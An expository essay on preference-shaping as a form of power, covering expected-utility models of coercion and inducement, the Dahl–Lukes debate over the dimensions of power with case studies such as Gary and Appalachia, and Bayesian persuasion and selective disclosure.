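# Preference-shaping as a form of power: how one agent changes another's beliefs and wants to alter their choices

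## Power and the ways to change a choice

Preference-shaping means exercising power over someone by changing what they believe or want, without changing their options or the actual consequences of those options. It differs from coercion, which works by threats, and from inducement, which works by payment or other rewards. Parents, advertisers, churches and governments all shape preferences, and so do AI systems that talk with people or choose what they see. *Power, Soft or Deep?* (Baumann and Cramer, 2017) finds the idea in the work of Étienne de La Boétie, who wrote of "voluntary servitude" in the sixteenth century.

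A simple model of choice shows what sets the three apart. A person compares options by what they think will follow from each and by how much they want it:

EU(x) = Σ p(s|x) × u(s), summed over the outcomes s

Here x is an option and s is a possible outcome of choosing it. The term p(s|x) is how likely the person thinks s is if they choose x, and u(s) is how much they want s. EU stands for expected utility, the average of u(s) over the possible outcomes, with each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Hardly anyone does this sum in their head, and Baumann and Cramer use the model only to describe choices, not to recommend how people should make them.

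In their example, someone with an afternoon off prefers to walk if it is sunny and read if it rains. The person's choice depends on these preferences and on what they believe about the weather. If someone else convinces them that rain is coming, they will stay in, even though their preferences haven't changed. The name "preference-shaping" is therefore a little loose, since it covers changes to beliefs (p) as well as to preferences (u). Below, "want" and "preference" always mean u.

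### Power over another person

Definitions of power usually start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner who "commands" the traffic to keep right has no power over the drivers, because they would keep right anyway, while a policeman who directs them off their normal route does have power over them.

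He also put a number on it. Suppose the chance that a student called Jones will read a certain book over the holidays is 1 in 100, and that a polite request from his teacher leaves it there. The teacher then threatens to fail him, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The amount of power is the difference between the two probabilities, the one with the teacher's act and the one without it:

M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

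If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power. For M to count as power, A's act must come before B's response and be connected to it in some way. A need not intend the result. Dahl imagines a father whose son reliably goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn, which makes M negative. The number also means little unless one specifies what A did and which response A wanted.

Baumann and Cramer object that the definition is too broad. If one person asks another the time and hears "three o'clock", the first has got the second to say something they otherwise wouldn't have, but this is surely not power. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance, and they define it as the ability to secure cooperation even from people who were at first unwilling. Their definition excludes asking the time, but it fits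 preference-shaping less well, because if someone shapes a person's wants early enough, that person may never be unwilling and so may never resist.

The broader definition suits the subject better, but it needs one addition. Dahl measured only actions, so he would miss a change in what someone wants until they acted on it. Power over someone is therefore the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise have done, or to want what they would not otherwise have wanted. The drawback is that this includes harmless influence. Baumann and Cramer deny that rational argument is power over anyone, since recognising a good argument takes as much ability as making one. Under the broad definition it is power, but that does not imply that it is wrong.

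M does not show how A got the result. If the teacher had praised the book so well that Jones was eager to read it, M could still have been 0.98. One has to go back to the formula to see the difference.

### Where each kind of influence enters

Suppose a worker is deciding whether to join a union. If the union succeeds, each member gains something worth 10 to them, and if it fails they gain nothing. The worker puts the chance of success at 0.5. Joining costs 3 either way, in dues and trouble. Joining is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, staying out is worth 0, and the worker joins. (The gain goes to members only. A worker who could enjoy it without joining would face a different problem.)

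An employer who would rather the worker stayed out has several ways to bring that about.

| What the employer does | Kind of influence | Worth of joining | Worth of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 | 0 |
| Locks the worker in on the day of enrolment | Force | Not available | 0 |
| Attaches a penalty of 4 to joining | Coercion | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| Pays a bonus of 3 for staying out | Inducement | 2 | 3 |
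| Convinces the worker that the chance of success is 0.2 | Preference-shaping, by belief | 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Brings the worker to value success at 4 | Preference-shaping, by want | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

Force removes an option, so the victim has nothing left to compare. In Baumann and Cramer's example, a bidder at an auction can't bid because a stronger rival holds his arm down. Not everyone treats force as separate from coercion. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener divides coercion into a physical kind and a "volitional" kind that works through the victim's own decision, and reports that some legal writers consider imprisonment the clearest case of coercion. Separating force from coercion is useful here because force bypasses the victim's reasoning, while the other kinds of influence all need it.

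Coercion and inducement change the payoffs, the actual consequences of each option. The penalty makes joining worse, and the bonus makes staying out better. The worker wants the same things as before and, given those wants, is right to stay out.

In the last two rows, the worker's options and their payoffs stay the same. A labour inspector would find no locked door, fine or bonus, and the union's dues and real chances of success would be unchanged. The worker would sincerely say they had thought it over and decided against. The choice looks free, and an outsider who checks only the options and payoffs cannot see that someone else influenced it.

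Neither change has to be large. Joining is the better option only while the believed chance of success times the value placed on success is more than 3. If the believed chance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, joining is still better by 1. If the value falls from 10 to 7 instead, joining is better by 0.5. If both fall, joining is worth 0.4 × 7 − 3 = −0.2, so two shifts that would each have failed alone are together enough to change the choice.

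Nothing in the arithmetic depends on whether 0.2 is the right figure. The employer might be lying about the union's prospects or might be the first person to tell the worker the truth, and the effect on the choice is identical. It is also possible to redirect someone completely without touching their wants. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, discusses a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, perhaps because he earns a dollar for each car that ends up there. They still want to reach Pinsk. (Whether he has manipulated them or merely lied to them is something philosophers dispute.)

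### Threats and bluffs

The table makes coercion look simpler than it is, because a threat also has to work through a belief. A penalty can't deter a worker who has never heard of it. Suppose the worker thinks there is a chance q that the employer will impose the penalty of 4. Joining is then worth 2 − 4q, and the threat succeeds only if q is above one half. In the strict terms of the formula, a threat changes p, just as a rumour about the union's chances does.

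A sincere threat changes the world along with the belief, whereas belief-shaping in the narrower sense changes only the belief. When an employer sincerely threatens a penalty, the worker who expects it is correct, because the employer will impose it.

A bluff falls in between. If the employer has no means of imposing the penalty, joining is still worth 2, and the worker stays out because of a mistake. Judged by what has changed, this is a case of shaping beliefs. Yet it has the form of a threat, and the victim experiences it as one. Baumann and Cramer put bluffs aside as a risky and non-standard way of threatening people. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started most of the modern debate on coercion, gave conditions that let them in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises them, P coerces Q out of doing something when

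- P aims to stop Q from doing it;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- the claim indicates that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it;
- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q does not do it;
- part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The claim has to be credible but need not be true, so a successful bluff qualifies. It seems best to call a bluff a mixed case, coercion through a false belief, and to accept that the border is not sharp.

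### Threats and offers

Philosophers have had much more trouble distinguishing coercion from inducement. Threats and offers both have the structure "I will do C if and only if you do A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that either a robber or a pharmaceutical company could say "your money or your life". The difference between a threat and an offer is whether refusing leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, which requires a baseline for what would otherwise have happened.

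The bonus in the table shows the difficulty. Suppose the employer has for years paid everyone a holiday bonus worth 3, and now announces that union members will no longer get it. Joining is worth 2 and staying out is worth 3, as in the table. This is an offer compared with a workplace that never paid bonuses, but a threat compared with last year, because anyone who joins loses money they were counting on.

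In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer when compared with what normally happens, since refusal would leave the slave no worse off than usual, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's answer was to use the baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ, which here correctly makes the proposal a threat.

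Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should always matter. But customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard a company that cuts off people who do not pay their bills is coercing them. Alan Wertheimer instead used a moral baseline in every case. On his account, a threat proposes to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This gives the right result for the slave and the electricity company. But a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting properly, and Kiener reports that critics of moralised accounts still count the officer's threat as coercion.

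Some offers look coercive. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance, while also preventing anyone from building a boat. The work is better than starving, but Zimmerman still thought the offer coercive, because it should be compared with the life the person could have had if the employer had not kept them there. One might reply that stopping the boats is the coercion, and that the job offer merely takes advantage of it.

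These disputes matter a good deal for blame and consent but less for the model, since a threat and an offer both change payoffs and leave wants alone. Inducement may still be a form of power even if it leaves people better off. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange*, argues that every exchange relationship can be described in ordinary power terms without straining common sense, and the employer who offers the bonus does get the worker to do something they would not otherwise have done. To say that someone has shaped a person's beliefs or wants is also to compare them with the ones the person would have had without the influence, and that baseline is often harder to establish than last year's pay.

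### Galbraith's three kinds of power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made much the same division in *The Anatomy of Power* (1983). *Condign* power gets people to submit by making the alternative painful enough, *compensatory* power by rewarding them, and *conditioned* power by changing what they believe. Nederveen Pieterse (2005), in *Metamorphoses of Power*, calls them threat power, reward power and conditioning power. Unlike the table, Galbraith's division has no separate category for physical force.

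He thought the third kind was special because people do not experience it as submission. Once someone has won their belief, they take their obedience for "the product of the individual's own moral or social sense" (quoted in Athenarium's *The rule of three*). This is close to what the political theorist Steven Lukes calls the third dimension of power.

In practice, these kinds of power overlap. As Nederveen Pieterse observes, an agent with compensatory power can turn it into conditioned power by paying for advertising, public relations and political campaigns. Galbraith believed that history was moving away from punishment and towards reward and persuasion. One of his examples was that the United States army executed many deserters in the First World War and only one in the Second. Nederveen Pieterse reasonably doubts this trend, because the evidence comes mostly from within Western countries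 and the trend would have seemed implausible during the Vietnam War or the bloodier struggles of decolonisation.

Galbraith's conditioned power covers the last two rows of the table. Beliefs and wants need separate treatment because different things undo changes to them. Accurate news of the union's chances would lead the worker who puts them at 0.2 to join, but not the one who has come to value success at only 4. It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone which of the two has changed. The expected benefit of joining is 2 for both workers (0.2 × 10 and 0.5 × 4), so both stay out, and both would join if the cost of joining fell below 2.

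## Power over people who do not object

An employer who has led workers not to want a union will not face a strike or lose a vote over one. Nobody complains, so an observer who looks for power by looking for conflict will find none. Political scientists have disagreed about whether such cases involve power. Their debate grew out of a dispute over who ran American cities.

### Open decisions, agendas and wants

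In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter claimed that small elites dominated American politics, nationally and locally. Robert Dahl replied that neither had tested the claim. According to Lukes (2005) in *Power*, Dahl said a test required a well-defined elite, a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences conflicted with those of other groups, and evidence that it regularly won. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He recorded whose proposals succeeded, whose failed and who vetoed someone else's, then counted each person's successes. Different people succeeded on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

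Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's method counts only disputes that reach a decision. People also have power if they can stop a dispute from getting that far. Bachrach and Baratz called this a "nondecision", meaning a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, perhaps before anyone has voiced it. They found that the mayor and business leaders in Baltimore used appointments and task forces to keep the demands of black residents from becoming a political threat. Dahl's count would miss any demand that was kept from reaching a decision in this way.

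Bachrach and Baratz's account of power still required a grievance. If an investigator could find no conflict, open or hidden, they presumed that the consensus was genuine and suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could take the matter further.

Lukes thought their account of power was incomplete. In a 1974 essay, reissued in 2005 with two new chapters, he called winning open decisions the first dimension of power, controlling the agenda the second, and shaping what people think and want the third. He argued that power is most effective and most insidious when it prevents conflict from arising. People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe God ordained it.

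In the union example, the employer could win a vote on recognising the union, make sure nobody called one, or lead the workers not to want one. Daniel Little, in *Lukes on power*, reasonably objects that "dimensions" is an odd word for these, since it suggests quantities that vary independently. They are more like tools, and an employer might use all three.

### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes's main evidence came from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a study of why some American cities acted on dirty air much later than others. Crenson compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago passed controls in 1949 and Gary in 1962. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the town, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party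 organisation.

US Steel hardly had to do anything to keep pollution from becoming an issue. For a long time, its reputation for power and people's expectations of how it would react were enough. When activists did raise the issue, the company's executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position. One activist later wished there had been a fight, because then the activists might have made some progress.

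Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. The relationship was fairly weak. Lukes admits in an endnote that the highest of Crenson's correlations was 0.61 and that most were between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which for most of these is only 4 to 16 per cent.

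Crenson's comparison of the two towns is good evidence that a company can have power without doing anything visible, but much weaker evidence that it can shape what people want. Gary had activists who wanted clean air, and presumably their neighbours disliked the smoke too. Residents may have wanted clean air but thought it useless or risky to ask, so agenda control explains the delay at least as well as the shaping of wants does. Lukes places the study on the border between these two kinds of power. Crenson suggests that local institutions can affect what people choose to care about, but to show this he would have needed to know what Gary's residents cared about earlier, or in private.

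If cleaner air would have put people in Gary out of work, their silence may have been sensible. Lukes assumed in 1974 that cleaner air need not have led to job losses. In 2005 he added that if steelworkers did have to trade clean air against employment, national pollution controls would serve them best, because no town would then lose out by having them. That seems right, but in that case Gary's silence was due to a problem that no town could solve alone, and US Steel need not have changed what anyone wanted.

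People can also stay quiet because they are coerced. A closed smelter in Blackwell, Oklahoma, left behind lead, zinc and cadmium, and *Power, quiescence, and pollution* describes coercive methods that kept residents from mobilising.

### An Appalachian mining valley

Gaventa's study of a poor coal-mining valley in Kentucky and Tennessee makes a stronger claim about wants. Outside companies, British at the time, owned the valley's land and minerals. Gaventa asked why people there seemed to put up with glaring inequality when one might have expected them to revolt. He published the research as a book in 1980 and looks back on it in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018).

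His historical explanation was that, over time, the companies' control of land and minerals brought some issues and voices into politics and kept others out. In its extreme form, this power led people to accept and even defend an unjust order. *Power and Powerless* (2014) quotes Gaventa's line from the book that "powerlessness serves to re-enforce powerlessness". The idea is that people who keep losing stop trying and may eventually come to accept their situation.

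Agenda control would be enough to explain the residents' inaction if they had resented the companies all along but had no way to act. It explains less well why some people defended the arrangement, because being kept out of politics does not by itself give people an obvious reason to speak up for those who excluded them. Gaventa's case is therefore better evidence than Crenson's that power shaped what people wanted, provided that these defenders meant what they said.

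### What people would otherwise have wanted

In an open conflict it is fairly easy to say what power did. If two sides want different things and one of them gives way, it would presumably have done as it wanted had the other side not stopped it. Contentment gives no such clue, and this leads to a difficulty:

1. To say that A's power produced B's contentment is to say that B would otherwise have wanted something else.
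2. B has never expressed this other want.
3. So either B must reveal it under different conditions, or somebody else must decide what it is.
4. If somebody else decides, they can find power wherever people disagree with them.
5. If B is to reveal it, someone must say which conditions count, and why.

Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's approach, objected that if an analyst can tell workers what their "real" interests are, the analyst can dismiss any who disagree as victims of "false consciousness", and nothing they do can prove the analyst wrong. Raymond Wolfinger made a similar objection. When people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either power prevented them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

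Lukes argued in 1974 that B must decide what B's real interests are. They are what B would choose "under conditions of relative autonomy", and especially independently of A's power. He therefore proposed watching what people do when power over them relaxes. His examples included the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's observation that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut its ties with the faithful, and the reaction of Czechs when their government loosened its controls in 1968. Low castes in India also acted in ways that cast doubt on their apparent agreement to the caste system. Those that grew richer often took up Brahmin customs in order to rise, although the system forbade this in theory, and many Untouchables left Hinduism for Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality.

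Climbing a hierarchy is weaker evidence than converting to escape it, because people who climb may well accept the hierarchy. Lukes grants that such evidence is never conclusive. When one group's power weakens, another group often begins to exert its own. Missionaries and revolutionary governments, for example, have their own reasons for shaping what people want. Ted Benton, an early critic, asked how anyone could know that A had lost enough power, or that a third party had not taken A's place.

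Baumann and Cramer think the answer is circular. As they read it, people's preferences are under the influence of power if they have had no genuine choice, and they have had no genuine choice if they were under the influence of power. This does look circular as a general definition of real interests, but a researcher can often use a narrower comparison. The people of East Chicago had also grown up under many kinds of influence, but not under a single dominant steel company, and that was one of the differences that interested Crenson. This applies Dahl's comparison, with and without A's act, to what people want instead of what they do.

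Such a comparison can show at most that A changed B's wants, not that the change was bad for B. Separating these two claims removes much of the charge of paternalism, since one can say that a company changed what its workers want without claiming to know what they ought to want. Lukes needs the second claim too, because his main subject is domination, which on his account works against people's interests. In 1974 he defined all power as working against people's interests. By 2005 he considered that a mistake, since power can also serve the people subject to it, but he kept the concept of real interests in his account of domination.

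His later version is more modest. He denies that a final list of real interests exists and says that what counts as a real interest depends on what the analyst is trying to explain. He now uses "false consciousness" to mean only that others have misled people, for instance through censorship or by making an arrangement look natural when it could be otherwise. He admits that calling people misled requires a judgement from outside. To the charge of condescension, he replies that even the liberal John Stuart Mill thought men had brought women up to want submission, though Mill also recognised that more and more women saw through it.

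Lukes's best example is of women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reported that their members soon stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Because the women changed their own minds, the example answers the charge of paternalism better than any theory of interests could. But the groups may also have shaped their members' wants, and Lukes accepts that the example is convincing only if there was no such outside pressure.

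### Public compliance and private dissent

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott doubted that people who seem content with their subordination really are. His book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) draws on studies of slavery, serfdom, untouchability, colonial rule and prisons. It opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. Scott called the deference people perform in front of their masters the "public transcript". Among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and religious gatherings, they express a "hidden transcript" of resentment and hope. They also express it in public, disguised in jokes, songs and rumours.

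If Scott is right, many people whose wants seem to have been shaped know what they want but keep quiet out of prudence, which makes them victims of coercion rather than preference-shaping. Scott also rejected the weaker theory that subordinate people merely think their situation is inevitable. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and nearly always lost, so if anything they overestimated their chances. He allowed some exceptions, such as people who expect to rise in the hierarchy and people in thought-reform camps where nobody can speak freely.

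Watching what people do when power relaxes may not show whether that power had shaped their wants. If a regime loosens its grip and crowds come out to protest, the regime may have been shaping their wants and stopped, or they may have hated it all along and can now admit it. We can't tell which from the protest alone. A record of what people had been saying in private would help. How quickly they changed is also a clue, since people can drop a pretence in a day, while wants that formed over a lifetime should take longer to change.

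Lukes replies that Scott took most of his evidence from openly brutal systems, where people have every reason to resent their masters and to hide it. Where coercion is milder, it is harder to tell what people's silence means. Lukes accepts that people hide what they think but asks, "What about all the unwise peasants?" One person can also accept someone's authority while resenting how they use it. Neither theory alone can cover this range of behaviour. Scott showed that public compliance by itself is poor evidence that power has shaped what people want, but not that power never does so.

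Scott made this criticism of the Appalachian study, and Gaventa now calls it one of the most useful he received. He concedes that by asking why people were quiet he risked underestimating their resistance. Over the following decades, small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled grew into two large community organisations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Activist research into who owned the land helped to start these organisations. This history fits either view, since residents may have learned something new from the research, or they may have already resented the companies and used the findings to organise.

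### Benefit, intention and responsibility

An arrangement can suit a group that did nothing to bring it about. The political scientist Keith Dowding, in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), called this "systematic luck". Governments want a growing economy for their own reasons, so they often adopt policies that businesses like, whether or not businesses ask for them. Some groups therefore do well repeatedly because of how society works, and their success does not prove that they exercised power.

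Lukes, by contrast, thinks people have even more power if they can get what they want without acting, because of others' attitudes or a favourable alignment of social forces. This goes too far if it counts everyone whom circumstances favour as powerful. A landowner may profit from a new railway without having any power over its route. Asking what would have happened if the beneficiaries had wanted the opposite helps to distinguish power from luck. If US Steel had asked for clean air, Gary would probably have acted sooner, so the company did have power over the issue. The railway would have come whatever the landowner wanted, so the landowner's profit was luck.

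Lukes also thinks that power does not have to be intentional. A group can exercise it through inaction and without knowing the effects, as long as its members could have found out and acted differently. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug has power over the public even if its scientists did not know of the danger, because they could have checked. Lukes says that cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. That seems to confuse power with blame. The companies got people to smoke both before and after the discovery, and their ignorance is only a reason not to blame them for the harm.

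Michel Foucault's account of power largely does without a powerful agent. He thought power works through norms of sanity, health and sexuality, which people learn and then enforce on themselves. His best-known image is the Panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which inmates behave as if a guard were always watching because they can never be sure whether one is. On this view, power helps make people who they are, and they may have no earlier or truer wants to compare with their current ones.

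Lukes objects that the extreme version of Foucault's view would make resistance unintelligible, and notes that Foucault later gave it up. Lukes also borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that people generally come to like the food they ate as children. If that counts as domination by their culture, the word "domination" is no longer useful. Foucault is surely right that norms can shape wants without anyone planning it. But his view is less useful for judging what a particular company or government has done, because that requires an agent whose influence one can imagine removing.

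In a 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes still attributes power to people and groups, not to structures, machines or algorithms. But by his drug-company test, a firm could have power over people through an algorithm if it could find out what the algorithm did to them. Lukes also warns in the preface that the search for hidden power can lead to conspiracy theories.

### Soft power

The political scientist Joseph Nye popularized a related idea, "soft power", which he described as the ability to shape what others want rather than threaten or pay them. He was thinking mainly of countries, especially the United States. His three means of soft power were framing the agenda, persuasion, and attraction through sources such as culture, political values and policies that others consider legitimate.

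Baumann and Cramer argue that most of what Nye calls soft power does not change preferences. If American delegates keep a topic off NATO's agenda, the other members may still want what they wanted before. A rich country may attract immigrants, but they already wanted to be prosperous. Baumann and Cramer also argue that if all countries attracted one another equally, none would have power over the rest. They conclude that Nye's concept is too confused to be of much use, although they think he was right that power over preferences exists and deserves more study.

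Their criticism concerns preferences in the strict sense, but some soft power works through beliefs. A government that convinces foreigners that an alliance will make them safer has changed what they expect, even if they value safety as much as before. This can alter their choice, just as the employer's claim about the union's chances altered the worker's. Attraction alone, however, can work without anyone shaping a person's beliefs or wants, as when someone moves to a rich country simply because it is rich.

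## Changing beliefs by choosing what someone learns

An employer may be able to make a worker doubt the union's chances without lying, by choosing which true things the worker hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that this can work even on someone who reasons perfectly, knows what the employer is trying to do, and can discount what they hear accordingly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

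In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts. She and the prosecutor both initially believe that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. By law, he must then report the full result.

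If he finds out nothing, the judge always acquits, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He can do better than this with a less accurate investigation, one that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Report | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's decision |
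|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

The judge interprets the report using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. One takes all the cases in which the evidence would appear and asks in what share of them the hypothesis is true:

P(guilty, given a "guilty" report) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

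This is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty. She has made no mistake in her reasoning. Half the people she convicts are guilty, as she believes, and she knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, because the judge is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone. She would then have been right about the 70 innocent defendants, and now she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones, also 70 in total. On Dahl's measure, the prosecutor's power is 0.6 if we compare his investigation with none, but only 0.3 if we compare it with one that uncovers the truth.

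The prosecutor's best investigation is one whose "guilty" report leaves the judge just willing to convict. If the report made her any surer, he could design the investigation to report a few more innocent people as guilty, and she would still convict. His success therefore depends heavily on her standard of proof. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, where t is above 0.3, his highest possible conviction rate is 0.3/t. At a standard of 0.9, that is one third, slightly more than the 30% he would get if the investigation always revealed the truth.

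### Spreading beliefs around the prior

A prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the belief held afterwards. The judge's posterior is 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 40 per cent, so it averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. A rational person's average posterior must equal their prior. If the judge expected the investigation to leave her more convinced of guilt on average, she should already be more convinced.

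Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that rationality requires only that a receiver's possible posteriors average to her prior. For any set of posteriors that meets this condition, some investigation will produce it. A sender therefore can't change a rational receiver's average belief, but can choose which beliefs she might end up with and how widely they spread around that average.

The best spread can be found by plotting the prosecutor's chance of a conviction against the judge's belief. The chance is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. An investigation with two possible results corresponds to two points on this graph, and the prosecutor's overall chance of a conviction is the height of the straight line between them at the prior, 0.3. Full disclosure joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, which gives a height of 0.3. The best line joins the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5, which gives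 a height of 0.6.

Repeating this for every prior gives a curve that rises in a straight line to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and stays there, like a string stretched over the top of the graph. Economists call this curve the *concavification* of the graph. The sender gains from persuasion wherever the curve lies above the graph, which here means at any prior above 0 and below 0.5. From 0.5 upwards the judge convicts anyway, so the prosecutor gains nothing by investigating.

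Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) traces the method to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The worry then was that American negotiating tactics might give the Russians clues about the American arsenal.

### Why the sender has to be believed

The prosecutor can influence the judge only if he can commit himself to reporting what he finds. If he were free to say anything, he would say "guilty" every time, and *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that the judge would then ignore him and always acquit.

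The law sometimes commits a sender to disclosing what they find. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and they will volunteer the unfavourable evidence anyway. Medical researchers commit themselves by registering a trial before they enrol anyone, and schools do so by announcing a grading policy. Politicians and advertisers often have no such commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as they would by communicating in any other way, so the 60 per cent conviction rate in their example is best read as a ceiling.

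A sender can sometimes reach the ceiling without a formal promise, though. A sender who is free to withhold results can do just as well, provided that he cannot fake them and the receiver knows which investigation he chose. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes another way, in which the sender repeats an experiment and reveals only the result that best suits him. Suppose a forensic test incriminates every guilty defendant and about 24 per cent of innocent ones. If the prosecutor runs it twice and shows the judge the more damning result, the chance that an innocent defendant looks guilty is 1 − 0.76², or about 3/7. If the judge knows that he ran it twice, an incriminating result again leads her to put the probability of guilt at 0.5, and she convicts.

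### Rivals and the receiver's own sources

The prosecutor's position is fragile because the judge is only just willing to convict. Suppose the defence can also order tests, and it orders one for the 60 defendants with a "guilty" report. This test exposes one in ten of the guilty and never implicates the innocent. Three defendants are now certainly guilty. Of the other 57, only 27 (47 per cent) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 57.

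The prosecutor would respond with another test, and the defence with another. According to Kamenica, this stops when no sender would gain by giving the receiver more information, whichever of the remaining beliefs the receiver holds. In the courtroom, where the two sides want opposite verdicts, that happens only when the judge is certain whether each defendant is guilty or innocent. She then convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

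This is a good argument for hearing both sides, but it assumes that each side can order any test it likes and that the judge sees every result. The general finding is also weaker than the courtroom case. Competing senders never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded, but they may reveal different things, and some receivers would prefer what the colluding senders would have revealed. Even this guarantee can fail if a sender can't add what the others leave out. For example, a union with no access to a company's accounts can't correct a selective summary of them.

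The receiver may also gather information herself. After a "guilty" report, even a little more information would be valuable to the judge, since she is undecided between convicting and acquitting. If the prosecutor expects her to check, he may have to provide stronger evidence from the start. Kamenica reports a result by Matyskova that the threat of such checking can never help the sender but may help or, surprisingly, harm the receiver.

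### Silence as bad news

Often the sender already has the facts and must decide which to disclose. In Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder what other charts the salesman has.

Economists have an argument, known as *unraveling*, that such a customer can learn everything by being suspicious. Suppose furnaces have quality ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller knows his furnace's rating and can prove it at no cost.

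1. If every seller stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to show their ratings.
2. Silence would then indicate a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs.
3. Silence would now indicate a 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs too.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and customers can infer their rating from their silence.

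The argument holds only if customers are sure that the seller has a rating. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test of quality is occasionally inconclusive, which gives him an excuse for being vague. If one seller in five has no rating, and these sellers' furnaces are average, customers can't tell them from sellers who stay silent to hide a 1 or a 2. Customers who take this into account will value a silent seller's furnace at about 2.08, so a seller with a 2 does slightly better by staying silent.

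Secrecy does not always help the sender. In Escudé (2026), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the sender investigates in secret but can misreport the findings only to a limited extent. The receiver is as suspicious as possible in response and learns everything the sender discovered.

Real people are less suspicious than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders in a simple laboratory game disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, so they had good reason to withhold bad news. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders revealed more bad news because they expected receivers who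 saw only one attribute to be more suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

### When receivers neglect selection

A seller can mislead by what they say as well as by saying nothing. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared the two in an experiment with 414 students in New York. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, each equally likely, and saw some balls drawn from it. The letter A was on 45 per cent of the balls in a red urn and 10 per cent of those in a yellow urn. The sender could show the receiver one ball (three in some sessions) but could not alter it. The receiver then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the urn's colour.

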